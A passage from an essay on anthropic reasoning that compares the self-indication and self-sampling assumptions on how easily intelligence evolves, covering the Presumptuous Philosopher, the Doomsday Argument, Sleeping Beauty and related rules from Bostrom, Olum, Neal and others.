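The physicists have no evidence for either theory until they do their experiment, but biologists already have evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, and SIA can outweigh that evidence.

Shulman and Bostrom's bet shows how confident SIA makes its user that Hard Intelligence is false. Even if the biological evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, the user should stake ten billion dollars against it to win a cent. The user should refuse only if that evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by more than 10⁹⁸⁸ to 1.

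No real evidence could be that strong. If each experiment has one chance in a million of misleading us, and their errors are independent, 167 experiments in a row would have to support Hard Intelligence to overcome the effect of SIA. But errors aren't fully independent, because biologists share theories and methods. Suppose there is one chance in 10³⁰ that all the experiments share a mistake that would make them support Hard Intelligence even if it were false. Then no number of experiments can favour Hard Intelligence by more than 10³⁰ to 1, and users of SIA will never believe it.

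Defenders of SIA can accept evidence for Hard Intelligence and still favour Non-hard Intelligence. Suppose every civilisation finds this evidence if Hard Intelligence is true, and only one in 10²⁴ finds it if Non-hard Intelligence is true. Non-hard Intelligence implies about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many civilisations, so it still implies about 10⁹⁷⁶ times as many that have the evidence. A doctor reasons similarly about a positive test for an extremely rare disease, since most positive results will come from healthy people. But the doctor knows how rare the disease is from counts of actual patients, whereas SIA compares the populations of two possible worlds, at most one of which exists.

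### Accepting the philosopher's answer

Olum thinks the comparison between possible worlds is legitimate and that the philosopher is right, provided the two theories were equally probable before anyone considered the number of observers. Suppose the physicists had settled on a single theory in which many universes exist, some a trillion times larger than others. The philosopher could then say with confidence that we live in one of the large ones. Olum gives the same answer when only one universe exists and we don't know whether it is large or small.

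This defence also applies to evolution, even when the biological evidence points the other way. Suppose intelligence evolves easily in one half of the universe and only with extreme difficulty in the other. If both halves exist, nearly everyone with evidence for Hard Intelligence lives in the easy half and has been misled, so the ten-billion-dollar bet is a good one. The bet looks reckless only if we refuse, as Olum's critics do, to treat possible people the same as actual people.

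Olum follows SIA even when a theory that implies few observers has made a correct prediction. The astronomer L. S. Marochnik suggested that planets form only around stars at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy, and the Sun turns out to be near that distance. If only one star in a hundred is, then under SSA the Sun's position favours Marochnik's theory by 100 to 1 over the theory that planets form everywhere. SIA favours neither theory, because the successful prediction only cancels the 100-to-1 disadvantage that Marochnik's theory had for implying fewer observers. Olum admits that this is counterintuitive. The same reasoning would apply to a theory that intelligence can evolve only on planets with a large moon, if such moons are rare.

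Ćirković (2001), in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, objects that Olum is assuming SIA when he gives Marochnik's theory this initial disadvantage. He also fears that SIA would mislead scientists. His example is early evidence that stars with planets had an unusual chemical composition. This evidence suggested that planets were uncommon, so a user of SIA would have been inclined to play it down. Astronomers have since found planets around a large share of stars, so SIA would have favoured the right conclusion here, though one success is only weak support for it.

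Carlsmith (2022) argues in *A Stranger Priority?* that SIA is better than SSA overall and calls the Presumptuous Philosopher "a bullet that we should consider biting". If SIA is the correct rule, it is correct for evolution as well as for physics. But a comparison between two imperfect rules can't justify a bet of ten billion dollars against a cent. Suppose the comparison leaves a one in ten chance that SIA is wrong, and that if SIA is wrong we should go by the biological evidence. Hard Intelligence would then have a probability of about one in ten, and the bet would be terrible.

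In *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022), the mathematician Olle Häggström responds to Bostrom by reversing his story. In his version, humanity has established that it is alone in the universe and has removed every risk of dying out early. The physicists again have two theories. The universe will last long enough for 10²⁴ observers under T1 and for 10³⁶ under T2. The philosopher now uses SSA. Being among the earliest people is a trillion times more probable under T1, so he declares T1 a trillion times more probable than T2. If the two philosophers swapped places, neither would disagree with the physicists. Häggström concludes that both rules lead to presumptuous conclusions, and suspects that no third rule avoids the problem.

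His story weakens the case for preferring SSA in general, but it doesn't make the confidence SIA implies about evolution any more reasonable. If the reference class contains only members of civilisations, SSA leaves Easy and Hard almost equally probable, so its users can rely on the biological evidence. They would overrule the biologists only if they chose a wider class, such as all conscious animals.

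Extreme odds can also arise without SIA. In *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022) compare a single universe with a multiverse of 10¹⁰⁰ universes, and give the multiverse a prior probability of one in a million. Suppose you read a 410-page book of random letters. So many such books are possible that probably nobody would ever read that particular one, even in the multiverse, but the probability that somebody does is nearly 10¹⁰⁰ times higher there than in a single universe. If you update on the fact that somebody read the book, the probability of the multiverse rises from one in a million to a percentage that begins with 94 nines. Almost any experience, including eating a sandwich, is detailed enough to have a similar effect.

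SIA also strongly favours the multiverse, because a multiverse would contain more people with your experience. Isaacs and colleagues don't claim to be happy with this, but they don't think being unhappy with it should be decisive. Their calculation also applies to evolution. The chance that somebody has exactly our experiences is about 10,000 times greater under Easy than under Hard, as long as it is small under both. To avoid the philosopher's conclusion, one must therefore both drop SIA and deny, as users of SSA do, that we can treat our evidence as the fact that somebody has these experiences.

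### A prior against large universes

Olum also suggests a way to keep SIA but disagree with the philosopher. Suppose a stranger promises you ten dollars tomorrow if you give him one today. You refuse, which suggests that you think he has less than a 10 per cent chance of paying. He raises the offer to ten million dollars and you still refuse, so you must now put the chance below one in ten million. To keep refusing, you have to lower the probability at least as fast as he raises the offer. Olum proposes that we might treat universes the same way, giving each a prior inversely proportional to its size. If T2's universe is a trillion times larger than T1's, its prior is a trillion times smaller, which cancels its advantage under SIA.

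Bostrom and Ćirković find the analogy weak. They argue that scientists prefer theories with few independent assumptions but have no such preference for universes with little matter, and that cosmologists readily accept enormous ones. Ćirković says he would happily give the stranger a dollar, unless he had another reason to doubt him. He thinks a slot machine is a better comparison because it doesn't raise suspicions about people's motives. If we don't know how the machine works, we should be more willing to risk a dollar on it when the advertised prize is a million dollars than when it is ten.

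Olum's prior makes no difference to the comparison between Easy and Hard, because both hypotheses agree about the size of the universe and so get the same prior probability. SIA still favours Easy by 10,000 to 1. Bostrom and Ćirković designed T3 and T4 to make this point. They also consider a prior that is inversely proportional to the number of observers. Easy would then start out 10,000 times less probable than Hard, and SIA would make the two equally probable. But this prior exactly cancels SIA, so there would be no reason to adopt SIA.

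Olum's prior divides a hypothesis's probability by the size of its universe, and SIA then multiplies it by the number of observers. Together they weight the hypothesis by the density of observers, the average number per unit of volume. Ćirković describes two universes with equal populations, one of which has a million times the volume because nearly all of it is empty of galaxies. SIA alone favours neither, but with Olum's prior it favours the smaller one by a million to one. A philosopher who used this combination could be as presumptuous as Bostrom's, telling cosmologists without making any observations that the universe has no such enormous empty regions.

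### Infinite universes

SIA gives infinite weight to any hypothesis with infinitely many observers like us. Unless its prior is zero, such a hypothesis therefore outweighs every hypothesis with finitely many, and Shulman and Bostrom say that users of SIA must give it probability 1. Enough experiments could eventually change the philosopher's mind if the numbers of observers were finite, but no amount of evidence can overcome an infinite weight. A user of SIA in a finite universe could therefore never discover that it was finite.

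The universe may well be infinite. *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (Bostrom, 2002) reports that the theories cosmologists most favoured at the time imply this. If there are infinitely many planets with life, infinitely many civilisations will evolve under Easy, under Hard and even under Hard Intelligence. SIA favoured Easy over Hard because 100,000 civilisations are 10,000 times as many as 10. When both numbers are infinite, that ratio is undefined.

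*Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* illustrates the finite case with lakes. Some contain mostly large fish and others mostly small ones, so if you catch a large fish, you are probably at a lake with mostly large fish. But if both kinds of lake contain infinitely many fish of each size, you can no longer count fish to work out how surprising your catch is.

SSA has less trouble than SIA with the bare fact that we evolved. It also has to divide infinity by infinity, but if the reference class contains only civilised beings, they all have this evidence, so any sensible way of defining the fraction gives 1. If the class also includes other animals, SSA faces the same difficulty as SIA.

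The usual remedy is to compare the density of civilisations, which is the number inside a sphere divided by the sphere's volume. If the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales, this density approaches a fixed value as the sphere grows, whatever point it is centred on. With an average of one living planet per unit of volume, the density is 0.1 under Easy and 0.00001 under Hard, so the ratio is again 10,000.

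Ćirković recommends using densities of observers for similar reasons. In one of his versions of the Presumptuous Philosopher, the rival theories imply 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ observers per cubic megaparsec (a cube about 3.3 million light years on each side). An infinite universe then has no advantage over a finite one because of its size. Ćirković thinks this version makes the philosopher's mistake more obvious. He calculates that even 10³⁶ observers in the whole visible universe would mean 10¹⁵ or more in each inhabited planetary system, which we already have good reason to disbelieve. But this doesn't count against SIA as defined earlier, which includes only observers who share our evidence. People on such crowded planets wouldn't share it, because they would know that their planets were crowded.

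Using densities requires assumptions that SIA doesn't supply. One is that we should count outwards through space. We can get almost any proportion from an infinite collection by choosing the order in which we count its members. Under Hard, for example, we could list a planet with a civilisation, then a living planet without one, and so on. Every living planet would eventually appear on the list, yet about half of those listed at any stage would have civilisations. Counting outwards through space gives 1 in 100,000 instead. This seems the more natural order in a uniform universe, but in one where inflation never completely stops, different ways of dividing up space and time can give different proportions. Isaacs and colleagues describe the choice between such methods, known as the measure problem, as an important open question.

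We also have to decide whether to count civilisations per unit of volume or per living planet. If life is 10,000 times more common under Hard, as in the earlier example, the number per unit of volume is the same under both hypotheses, but counting per living planet still favours Easy by 10,000 to 1.

The argument for SIA was that a world with more observers contains more people you might have been. In an infinite universe this argument doesn't favour Easy, because the civilisations under Easy and Hard can be paired one to one with none left over. Weighting by density instead treats us as if we had picked a place at random and found it inhabited, which was Whitmire's approach. Anyone who uses densities still needs an answer to Carter's point that we could only have found ourselves somewhere inhabited, and that answer can't just be that Easy implies more observers.

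### Invented populations

Very large finite populations are also a problem for SIA, because anyone can make up a theory that includes one. Olum imagines a crank who believes that every planet has hidden copies on "other planes", and that the number of copies is 10 raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰. The people on these copies can have exactly our evidence, so SIA counts them all. The crank argues that the chance that every reputable scientist is wrong, however small, is far greater than one divided by the number of copies. Under SIA, the theory is then almost certainly true.

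A general preference for simple theories isn't enough to block the argument. A theory needs only a few more symbols to imply 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ observers instead of 10¹⁰⁰, so a prior that falls with the length of a theory's description falls far too slowly to offset the extra observers. With infinitely many such theories, SIA may not give any probabilities at all. Suppose the first theory has a prior of 1/2 and implies 10 observers like us, the second has 1/4 and implies 100, the third has 1/8 and implies 1,000, and so on. The priors add up to 1. SIA multiplies each prior by the number of observers, which gives weights of 5, 25, 125 and so on. To turn these weights into probabilities, we would have to divide them by their total, which is infinite.

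Olum's prior removes the advantage of hidden copies if we count them towards the size of the universe. It also requires us to be extremely confident that the crank is wrong. Ćirković remarks that we would have to be trillions of trillions of times more confident of this than we are that there are no ghosts.

A related problem arises when a stranger claims that vast numbers of lives depend on whether you pay him. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* discusses a *leverage penalty*, which gives such a claim a lower prior the more people you could supposedly affect. Yudkowsky worries that extremely small priors would force us to reject some physical theories no matter how well designed the experiments supporting them were. He is not satisfied with the available reply to this worry, but he can't find a better prior than one that penalizes both leverage and complexity.

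Easy itself doesn't rely on invented people. It can't imply more than one civilisation per living planet, so with a fixed number of planets its advantage over Hard is limited. Adding hidden copies of every planet doesn't change the odds, because it multiplies the number of civilisations under both hypotheses by the same factor. But someone could invent a theory that ties the copies to one hypothesis. Suppose there is one chance in a trillion that every planet has 10²⁰ hidden copies if Hard is true, and no chance of any copies if Easy is true. The expected number of civilisations under Hard then rises from 10 to about a billion, and SIA now favours Hard over Easy by 10,000 to 1.

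Someone else could propose that the copies exist only if Easy is true, which would shift the odds back toward Easy. Most people would dismiss both proposals as silly, but under SIA we can safely ignore a theory with 10²⁰ copies only if its prior probability is well below 1 in 10²⁰. The simulation hypothesis also adds unseen observers, though there are independent reasons for taking it seriously.

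## Is the self-sampling assumption arbitrary?

SSA avoids SIA's extreme confidence about evolution only if the reference class is limited to civilised beings, and SSA itself doesn't require that limit. If the class consists of all conscious animals, SSA favours Easy about as strongly as SIA does. SSA's neutrality is therefore only as well justified as the choice of the narrower class.

### Who belongs to the class?

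In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) illustrates the problem with an imaginary machine called the Incubator, which tosses a fair coin. Whichever way the coin lands, the machine creates a man with a black beard in Room 1. If the coin lands heads, the machine also puts something in Room 2. You discover that you are the man in Room 1. How probable is it that the coin landed heads?

If the thing in Room 2 would be another man, and he would belong to your reference class, then you had a one in two chance of being in Room 1 on heads and were certain to be there on tails, so the probability of heads falls to 1/3. If it would be a rock, you could never have found yourself in Room 2, and the probability stays at 1/2. So you have to decide whether the thing in Room 2 belongs to your class, even though you know you are not it. Rocks are easy to exclude, but Bostrom's harder cases include gifted chimpanzees,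 Neanderthals, superintelligent computers, and people who can't follow the reasoning that SSA requires.

The philosopher John Leslie suggested that we can choose the reference class to suit the question, as long as we adjust our priors to match. Bostrom replies with an example. Suppose you are convinced that people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out at the same moment as humanity, and you think there is a 25 per cent chance of this happening before 2100. You could take all humans as your reference class, or only those who know about Crick and Watson. The two classes give different answers, but you have only one prior, so you can't adjust it to match both.

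If the reference class includes only people with exactly your evidence, you can't learn from that evidence, because everyone in the class has it under every hypothesis. Suppose there are three rooms with one man in each. One theory implies that two of the men have black beards and one has a white beard, and another theory implies the reverse. A man who finds that his beard is black should favour the first theory by 2 to 1, but with this class he stays at even odds. Scientists using this class could also never use an observation to choose between two theories of a universe so large that every possible observation is made by someone, if only by hallucinating.

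The reference class must therefore include some people whose evidence differs from yours, but it can't include rocks. Bostrom thinks the choice between these limits is partly subjective. Bayesians already accept that priors are partly subjective, but a prior is a belief about the world, so evidence can correct it, whereas it is hard to say what someone who chose the wrong reference class would be wrong about.

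### A reason to leave out animals

The arguments for SSA suggest one principled way to limit the reference class, which is to include only beings that can wonder which member of it they are. Bostrom imagines a hundred prisoners in a dungeon with ninety blue cells and ten red ones, where none can see their own cell's colour. If they all follow SSA and bet on blue, ninety of them win. Adding rocks to the class doesn't improve anyone's results, because a rock "cannot bet and cannot be wrong". The same is true of a worm, even a conscious one. Prisoners can also be unsure which prisoner they are, but anyone able to wonder about this knows they aren't a worm.

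This is a reason to restrict the class to beings who can ask how they came to exist, which is the class that makes SSA neutral between Easy and Hard. It isn't conclusive, because infants can't bet on probabilities either, and most adults in history never tried to reason this way. A more serious difficulty is that the same reason applies to everyone who will live after us, since they will presumably be able to reason as well as we can. If they belong to the class, SSA leads to a prediction about how many of them there will be.

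### The Doomsday Argument

Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, works through this prediction with two hypotheses: either 200 billion humans will ever live, or 200 trillion will. Suppose that after considering asteroids, nuclear war and other dangers, you give the smaller total a probability of 5 per cent. You then take into account that you are roughly the 60 billionth human. For simplicity, Bostrom assumes there are no other intelligent species.

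| | 200 billion humans | 200 trillion humans |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% | 95% |
| Chance that a random human is the 60 billionth | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
| Posterior under SSA | 98% | 2% |
| Posterior under SIA | 5% | 95% |

Under SSA, your place in the order of births is a thousand times more probable if the total is small, so the odds move from 19:1 against the smaller total to about 53:1 in its favour. Under SIA, as in God's Coin Toss, the larger population starts with an advantage, which raises its odds from 19:1 to 19,000:1. Your early place then cancels that advantage and returns the odds to 19:1. Olum relies on this cancellation, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Dennis Dieks. The formulas give the same result in one step. Each world contains exactly one 60 billionth human, so n(w) is 1 and SIA leaves each world's prior unchanged, while SSA divides it by that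 world's total population.

The argument doesn't strictly predict extinction. Bostrom mentions that the population could shrink and then last a very long time, or that our descendants could change so much that they no longer belong to our reference class.

SSA penalises large populations in the past as well as the future. Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, imagines archaeologists who find strong evidence that quadrillions of people just like us lived in prehistoric times. A philosopher who uses SSA would have to tell them that their data are probably wrong, because it would be surprising to be born so late. Lacki (2023), in *The Noonday argument*, calculates that in some cases the penalty exceeds 10⁴⁰ to 1. If astronomers discovered a civilisation that filled a galaxy, we would have to conclude that the astronomers had faked the data. Lacki adds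 that the same reasoning leads to solipsism, the belief that you are the only being that exists. On a recent estimate, 109 billion humans have been born so far, so SSA favours solipsism over that history by about 109 billion to 1.

### Lazy Adam

Some people accept the Doomsday Argument, since it is at least possible that humanity will end soon. Bostrom's stories about Adam and Eve are harder to accept. Adam and Eve are the first two humans, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. In one story, a serpent tells them that they can safely have sex, because Eve is almost certain not to conceive. If she did, they would be the first two of billions of people, which would be an enormous coincidence.

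In another story, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve resolve to have a child, which they can reliably do, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Suppose the chance of such a deer on any morning is 1 in 10,000, and a child would lead to two billion descendants. If the deer comes, Adam is one of two people, and if it doesn't, he is one of about two billion. Under SSA, he is therefore about a billion times more likely to find himself as Adam if the deer comes, so he should put the odds at about 100,000 to 1 in favour of its coming. Under SIA, the chance remains 1 in 10,000, because there is one Adam either way.

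Bostrom denies that this gives Adam magical powers. An outsider who knew the same facts but didn't belong to Adam's reference class would still give the deer a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming. Bostrom thinks that if people had actually tried the experiment, almost certainly no deer would have come. Adam's resolution is evidence for him that a deer is coming, but it doesn't cause the deer to come, just as a falling barometer is evidence of rain but doesn't cause it. The evidence misleads Adam, but every rule for reasoning about probabilities misleads some people in unusual positions, and Adam's position as one of the first two humans is extremely unusual.

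Adelstein replies that Adam's confidence is unreasonable in the first place, whether or not he turns out to be wrong. If a theory implied that people who feel lucky should give a coin a 90 per cent chance of landing heads, we would reject the theory without waiting for the toss.

Ćirković suggests that someone in Adam's position should expect never to carry out such a plan. Adelstein answers with a case that requires no plan. A random number generator will pick a number from 1 to 50, and a device will destroy the world only if the number is 47. Nothing else threatens humanity. If survival would make the total population a thousand times larger, SSA implies odds of about 20 to 1 in favor of the generator picking 47.

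### Sleeping Beauty

The main positive argument for SIA comes from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, which the philosopher Adam Elga made famous. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to the coin having landed heads?

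Elga's answer is one third. Suppose someone tells Beauty that it is Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait until that night to toss it, and she should surely give heads a probability of one half if a fair coin has not been tossed yet. Heads on Monday and tails on Monday are therefore equally probable. If someone tells her instead that the coin landed tails, she has no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday. So all three possibilities are equally probable, and the coin landed heads in only one of them. SIA gives the same answer if we count awakenings instead of people, because she wakes once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails.

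The philosopher David Lewis argued that Beauty should give heads a probability of one half, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake up at least once and so learns nothing new about the coin by waking. SSA gives the same answer if the reference class contains only her awakenings in the experiment. On this view, she splits the other half equally between tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday. If she then learns that it is Monday, she rules out Tuesday, which leaves heads twice as probable as tails. She should therefore give heads a probability of 2/3, even though the coin is fair and the researchers may not have tossed it yet. Lewis accepted this because he thought that learning the day gives her unusual evidence about the future.

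This is the same result as Adam's deer on a smaller scale, and Adelstein gives a more extreme version. A poker game at the end of the first day replaces the coin toss, and the researchers wake Beauty infinitely many times unless the game produces ten royal flushes in a row. If she learns that it is the first day, then by Lewis's reasoning she should be certain that the royal flushes will come.

The philosophers Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius support the answer of one third by changing the story slightly. In Dorr's version, the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, but if it lands heads, a bell rings an hour after she wakes on Tuesday. When she first wakes, there are four equally probable combinations of coin and day. If an hour passes and no bell rings, she can rule out heads on Tuesday. Only one of the three remaining combinations has heads, so the probability of heads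 is one third. In the original puzzle, the researchers let her sleep through that Tuesday instead. That difference seems irrelevant to Beauty when she is awake and hears no bell.

A similar argument applies to evolution, though the following example isn't in the works cited. Suppose each of the million planets starts with one person in a sealed room. After an hour most of them die, leaving survivors on 1 planet in 10 under Easy and 1 in 100,000 under Hard. If you survive, both SIA and SSA favour Easy by 10,000 to 1, as long as the reference class includes the dead. Now suppose the people who died had never existed. SIA still favours Easy by 10,000 to 1, but SSA favours neither. SSA's neutrality about evolution therefore depends on treating people who never lived quite differently from people who lived for an hour in sealed rooms on other planets.

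Users of SSA can reply that the two cases differ, because the people in the rooms could wonder whether they would survive, whereas nobody waits to find out whether they will exist. Bostrom argues that you should think of yourself as a sample from actual observers because only actual observers can think of themselves as samples from anything. But the dead can't observe their own deaths either, and we still agree that the survivors have learned something.

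### Does every alternative to SIA have this problem?

Adelstein argues that changing the reference class can't save SSA, because anyone who rejects SIA ends up agreeing with the serpent. The argument starts with an Adam who doesn't know who he is or what year it is. He considers two hypotheses, that the first human has enough descendants to bring the total to ten billion people and that the first human has none. Because Adam rejects SIA, the larger number of people doesn't make the first hypothesis more probable, and he gives each a probability of one half.

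Adam reasons that if there are ten billion people, he has only a one in ten billion chance of being the first, but if there is only one person, he is certain to be the first. God then tells him that he is the first human. By Bayes' rule, he should now favour having no descendants by ten billion to one. Suppose God also tells him that he will have the descendants unless twenty coins all land heads. The chance of twenty heads is about one in a million, but Adam should now consider it about 9,500 times more probable than not.

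Under SIA, Adam would have started with odds of ten billion to one in favour of the larger population, and the voice would have brought them back to even. Adelstein concludes that only SIA can avoid the absurd prediction.

The conclusion follows if Adam doesn't favour larger populations at the start, divides his belief evenly among the people he might be, and uses Bayes' rule when he learns which one he is. Accepting SIA means rejecting only the first of these assumptions. But a critic of SIA can reject the third instead, so the argument doesn't quite cover every alternative.

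### Changing the class from moment to moment

Bostrom does roughly this. He replaces observers with *observer-moments*, brief stretches of an observer's life, and allows a person to use different reference classes at different moments.

Suppose that in the Incubator the man in Room 2 would have a white beard, and that each man spends an hour in darkness before the lights come on. In the dark, all the observer-moments belong to one class, and the probability of heads is one half. Once the lights are on, a man who sees that his beard is black uses a class containing only observer-moments in which a man knows his beard is black. Every observer-moment in that class has his evidence whether the coin landed heads or tails, so the probability of heads is still one half. Bostrom avoids favouring the larger population in the dark, as SIA does, and the smaller one in the light, as SSA ordinarily does.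 Bostrom and Ćirković say that such a theory allows one to reject both SIA and the Doomsday Argument.

Bostrom justifies this by arguing that the man has lost a piece of information as well as gained one. In the dark, he knew "I am now someone who doesn't know the colour of his beard". That is no longer true, so his new evidence isn't just his old evidence plus the colour, and he doesn't have to apply Bayes' rule as if it were.

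One drawback is that the man, while still in the dark, can expect his confidence in heads to rise on average when he sees his beard. If it is white, he will be certain of heads, and if it is black, he will stay at one half. He gives a white beard a probability of 1/4, so on average he expects to end up at 5/8, although his current probability is one half. Adelstein objects that if you expect evidence to raise your confidence on average, you should already be more confident. Bostrom uses much the same argument earlier in the book against people who ignore the colour of their beards.

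Another problem is that the reference class has to change from case to case. In the example with three rooms, Bostrom needs men with black beards and men with white beards to share a class, since otherwise a man could learn nothing from the colour of his own beard. In the Incubator, he puts them in separate classes. The men know the colour of their beards in both cases, and the most obvious reason for treating the cases differently is that it produces the answers Bostrom wants.

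### Typicality without a random draw

Lacki offers an alternative called Weighted Fine Graining, which doesn't treat us as a random draw. The forecaster first describes the possible worlds in physical detail, from the outside, including every observation that anyone in them makes. Facts about which observer the forecaster is then determine how much weight to give different provisional assessments of the physical theories, rather than counting directly for or against a theory. The weights shift as the forecaster learns more about who and where they are.

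On this account, the Doomsday Argument fails when we apply it to ourselves. There is a 60 billionth human whether the total is 200 billion or 200 trillion, and nobody picked that person at random. The argument can still work for an outsider who picks a human at random and finds that the person was born early. Lacki also concludes that we can't assume we are typical and infer from our own situation what other intelligent species are like.

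The account avoids solipsism and doesn't need a reference class, but it is harder to use than SSA. A statement such as "intelligence evolves on 1 planet in 10" isn't detailed enough, because the results depend on which physical arrangements the forecaster counts as separate possibilities. The account also requires us to accept that an outsider and a member of the population can learn the same person's place in history and rightly draw different conclusions about how many people there will be.

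### Rejecting doomsday but staying neutral about evolution

Someone who rejects the Doomsday Argument may still want to stay neutral between Easy and Hard. Whether SSA allows both depends on the class, as we can see by extending the million-planet example. Suppose that every civilisation has either 200 billion members over its whole history or 200 trillion, and that the inhabitants know they are among the first 200 billion members of theirs. As before, each planet also has 10¹⁸ conscious animals. The table shows how far the evidence shifts the odds:

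| Rule and reference class | Shift towards short-lived civilisations | Shift towards Easy over Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, all conscious animals | almost none | 10,000 to 1 |
| SSA, all members of civilisations | 1,000 to 1 | almost none |
| SSA, only the first 200 billion members of each civilisation | none | almost none |
| SIA | none | 10,000 to 1 |

If the reference class includes all conscious animals, they so outnumber people that a longer human future barely changes the size of the class. This removes the Doomsday Argument, but the self-sampling assumption is then no longer neutral about how easily intelligence evolves. A class of all civilised beings keeps that neutrality but brings back the Doomsday Argument. To stay neutral without the Doomsday Argument, the class has to exclude animals and also the later members of every civilisation.

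Such a class is possible, but leaving out later people needs a better defence than leaving out animals, since later people can reason about their origins. Bostrom's approach suggests that they belong in a different class because they know that their civilisation lasted, which is relevant and which we don't know about ours. But people on a planet where intelligence evolved early also have relevant knowledge that we lack. If we leave them out too, everyone in the class will have evolved about as late as we did, and our late arrival will no longer be evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Anyone who uses SSA to learn from the fossil dates therefore has to explain why knowing that your civilisation lasted puts you in a different class but knowing that you evolved early doesn't.

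The sealed-rooms example challenges neutrality more directly because it doesn't involve predictions about the future. Anyone who thinks it makes no difference whether the people on the other planets died after an hour or never existed should favour Easy by 10,000 to 1, whatever they think of the Doomsday Argument.

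## Do other rules for reasoning from one's own existence settle the matter?

SSA and SIA both imply conclusions that many people find absurd, so several writers have looked for a better rule. Four of their proposals bear on how easily life or intelligence evolves. When we apply them to Easy and Hard, two favour Easy by about 10,000 to 1, like SIA; one is neutral, like SSA; and one can give either result.

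### Conditioning on every memory

Under SSA and SIA, part of your evidence is that you are a particular one of the universe's observers. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Neal (2006) proposes leaving this out. Under his rule, *full non-indexical conditioning*, your evidence is that someone, somewhere, has exactly your memories. You include every memory, however trivial, and favour the hypotheses under which such a person is most likely to exist.

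Neal uses an experiment to show why the trivial memories matter. Researchers recruit between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally probable, and put them in separate rooms to toss a coin three times. You get heads, tails, tails. If you knew only that some subject got this sequence, you would think it 6.9 per cent likely that there were 20 subjects and 0.9 per cent likely that there was one. But you also know that this subject has your age, your hair colour and your opinion of rice pudding. Each subject has only a tiny chance of matching you in all these ways, so the chance that somebody does is proportional to the number of subjects. The probability of 20 subjects rises to 9.5 per cent, and the probability of one falls to 0.5 per cent. You would get the same answer by reasoning that the researchers were more likely to recruit you for a larger experiment.

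The same reasoning works for planets. Let ε be the chance that a given civilisation includes somebody with exactly your memories. The chance that such a person exists on at least one of the N planets is 1 − (1 − pε)ᴺ, which is very nearly pNε when that product is small. This chance is therefore 10,000 times greater under Easy than under Hard, as is the expected number of civilisations. The calculation doesn't use a reference class.

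This agreement with SIA holds only if the universe is too small to contain duplicates of you. Neal estimates that a human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, and that even if each stored only one bit, there would be about 10 to the power 30 billion possible sets of memories. By a generous count, the observable universe has had at most 10⁴² observers. For you to expect a duplicate, the whole universe would have to be larger than the observable part by a factor with at least about thirty billion digits.

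In a universe that large, the advantage of Easy disappears. The table shows the odds for different numbers of people with your exact memories, including you:

| Expected number under Hard | Expected number under Easy | Odds of Easy to Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 9,950 to 1 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 6,300 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 to 1 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1 to 1 |

Once somebody with your memories is almost certain to exist under both hypotheses, additional people with those memories make no difference. In an infinite universe, somebody has your memories whatever is true, so the rule is neutral between Easy and Hard. But it is also neutral about nearly everything else, so you could learn nothing from any observation.

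Neal recognises this problem and recommends ignoring it for now. He doubts that local questions can depend on whether the universe is infinite or just extremely large. Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, likewise finds that the method works well in small finite cases but runs into problems in a large enough multiverse. Since many cosmologists take infinite universes seriously, a rule that works only if the universe is finite is at best provisional.

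The forum post *Anthropics* describes a second problem, caused by duplicates. Suppose the universe is equally likely to contain one copy of you or a hundred, all with the same memories. Somebody has your memories in either case, so you stay at even odds. Each copy then tosses a coin twenty times. Whatever sequence you get, a hundred copies are almost 100 times as likely as one to produce it, so you now favour the hundred copies by nearly 100 to 1. You could have predicted this change before the first toss. If all the copies later forget every toss but the last, the odds fall to about 2 to 1.

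The odds between Easy and Hard can shift in the same way. Someone in the fourth row of the table starts at 1.6 to 1, but after tossing a coin twenty times and memorising the results, that person would favour Easy by 9,950 to 1. It is hard to believe that anyone could learn how easily intelligence evolves by tossing coins.

### Companions in the stars

Neal also argues that the SIA answer is right when two theories agree about the size of the universe but disagree about how densely observers occupy it, as Easy and Hard do. (He thinks we can't draw clear conclusions when the theories disagree about its size.) He imagines intelligent beings made of plasma and magnetic fields, about a dozen of them in the atmosphere of every star. They have the same astronomical knowledge as we do, and once we notice them we can discuss it together.

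His own example is Marochnik's theory of where planets form, but the argument also applies to the million planets if each has its own star. The star-beings exist whether or not the nearby planet has a civilisation, so they are in the same position as the astronomer who examines a planet at random. When the beings in our Sun discover us, they should favour Easy over Hard by 10,000 to 1. If we use SSA with a class of civilised planet-dwellers, we stay at even odds. We would then disagree with them permanently, even though both sides know the same facts about the universe.

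Users of SSA can remove the disagreement by putting humans and star-beings in the same reference class. Star-beings are then a tiny minority of the class, but their share is 10,000 times larger under Hard, because Hard implies fewer planet-dwellers. When they realise what they are, they should favour Hard by 10,000 to 1, before looking at any planets. Discovering us then brings them back to even odds, in agreement with us. Neal considers the initial shift towards Hard as unreasonable as the Doomsday Argument, which has the same form.

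The result also depends on how many star-beings there are. If each star had trillions, they would outnumber planet-dwellers under both hypotheses, and everyone using SSA with the shared class would favour Easy by about 10,000 to 1. But the number of star-beings seems irrelevant to how easily intelligence evolves on planets. The wide class of conscious animals had the same problem, because the result depended on the number of worms.

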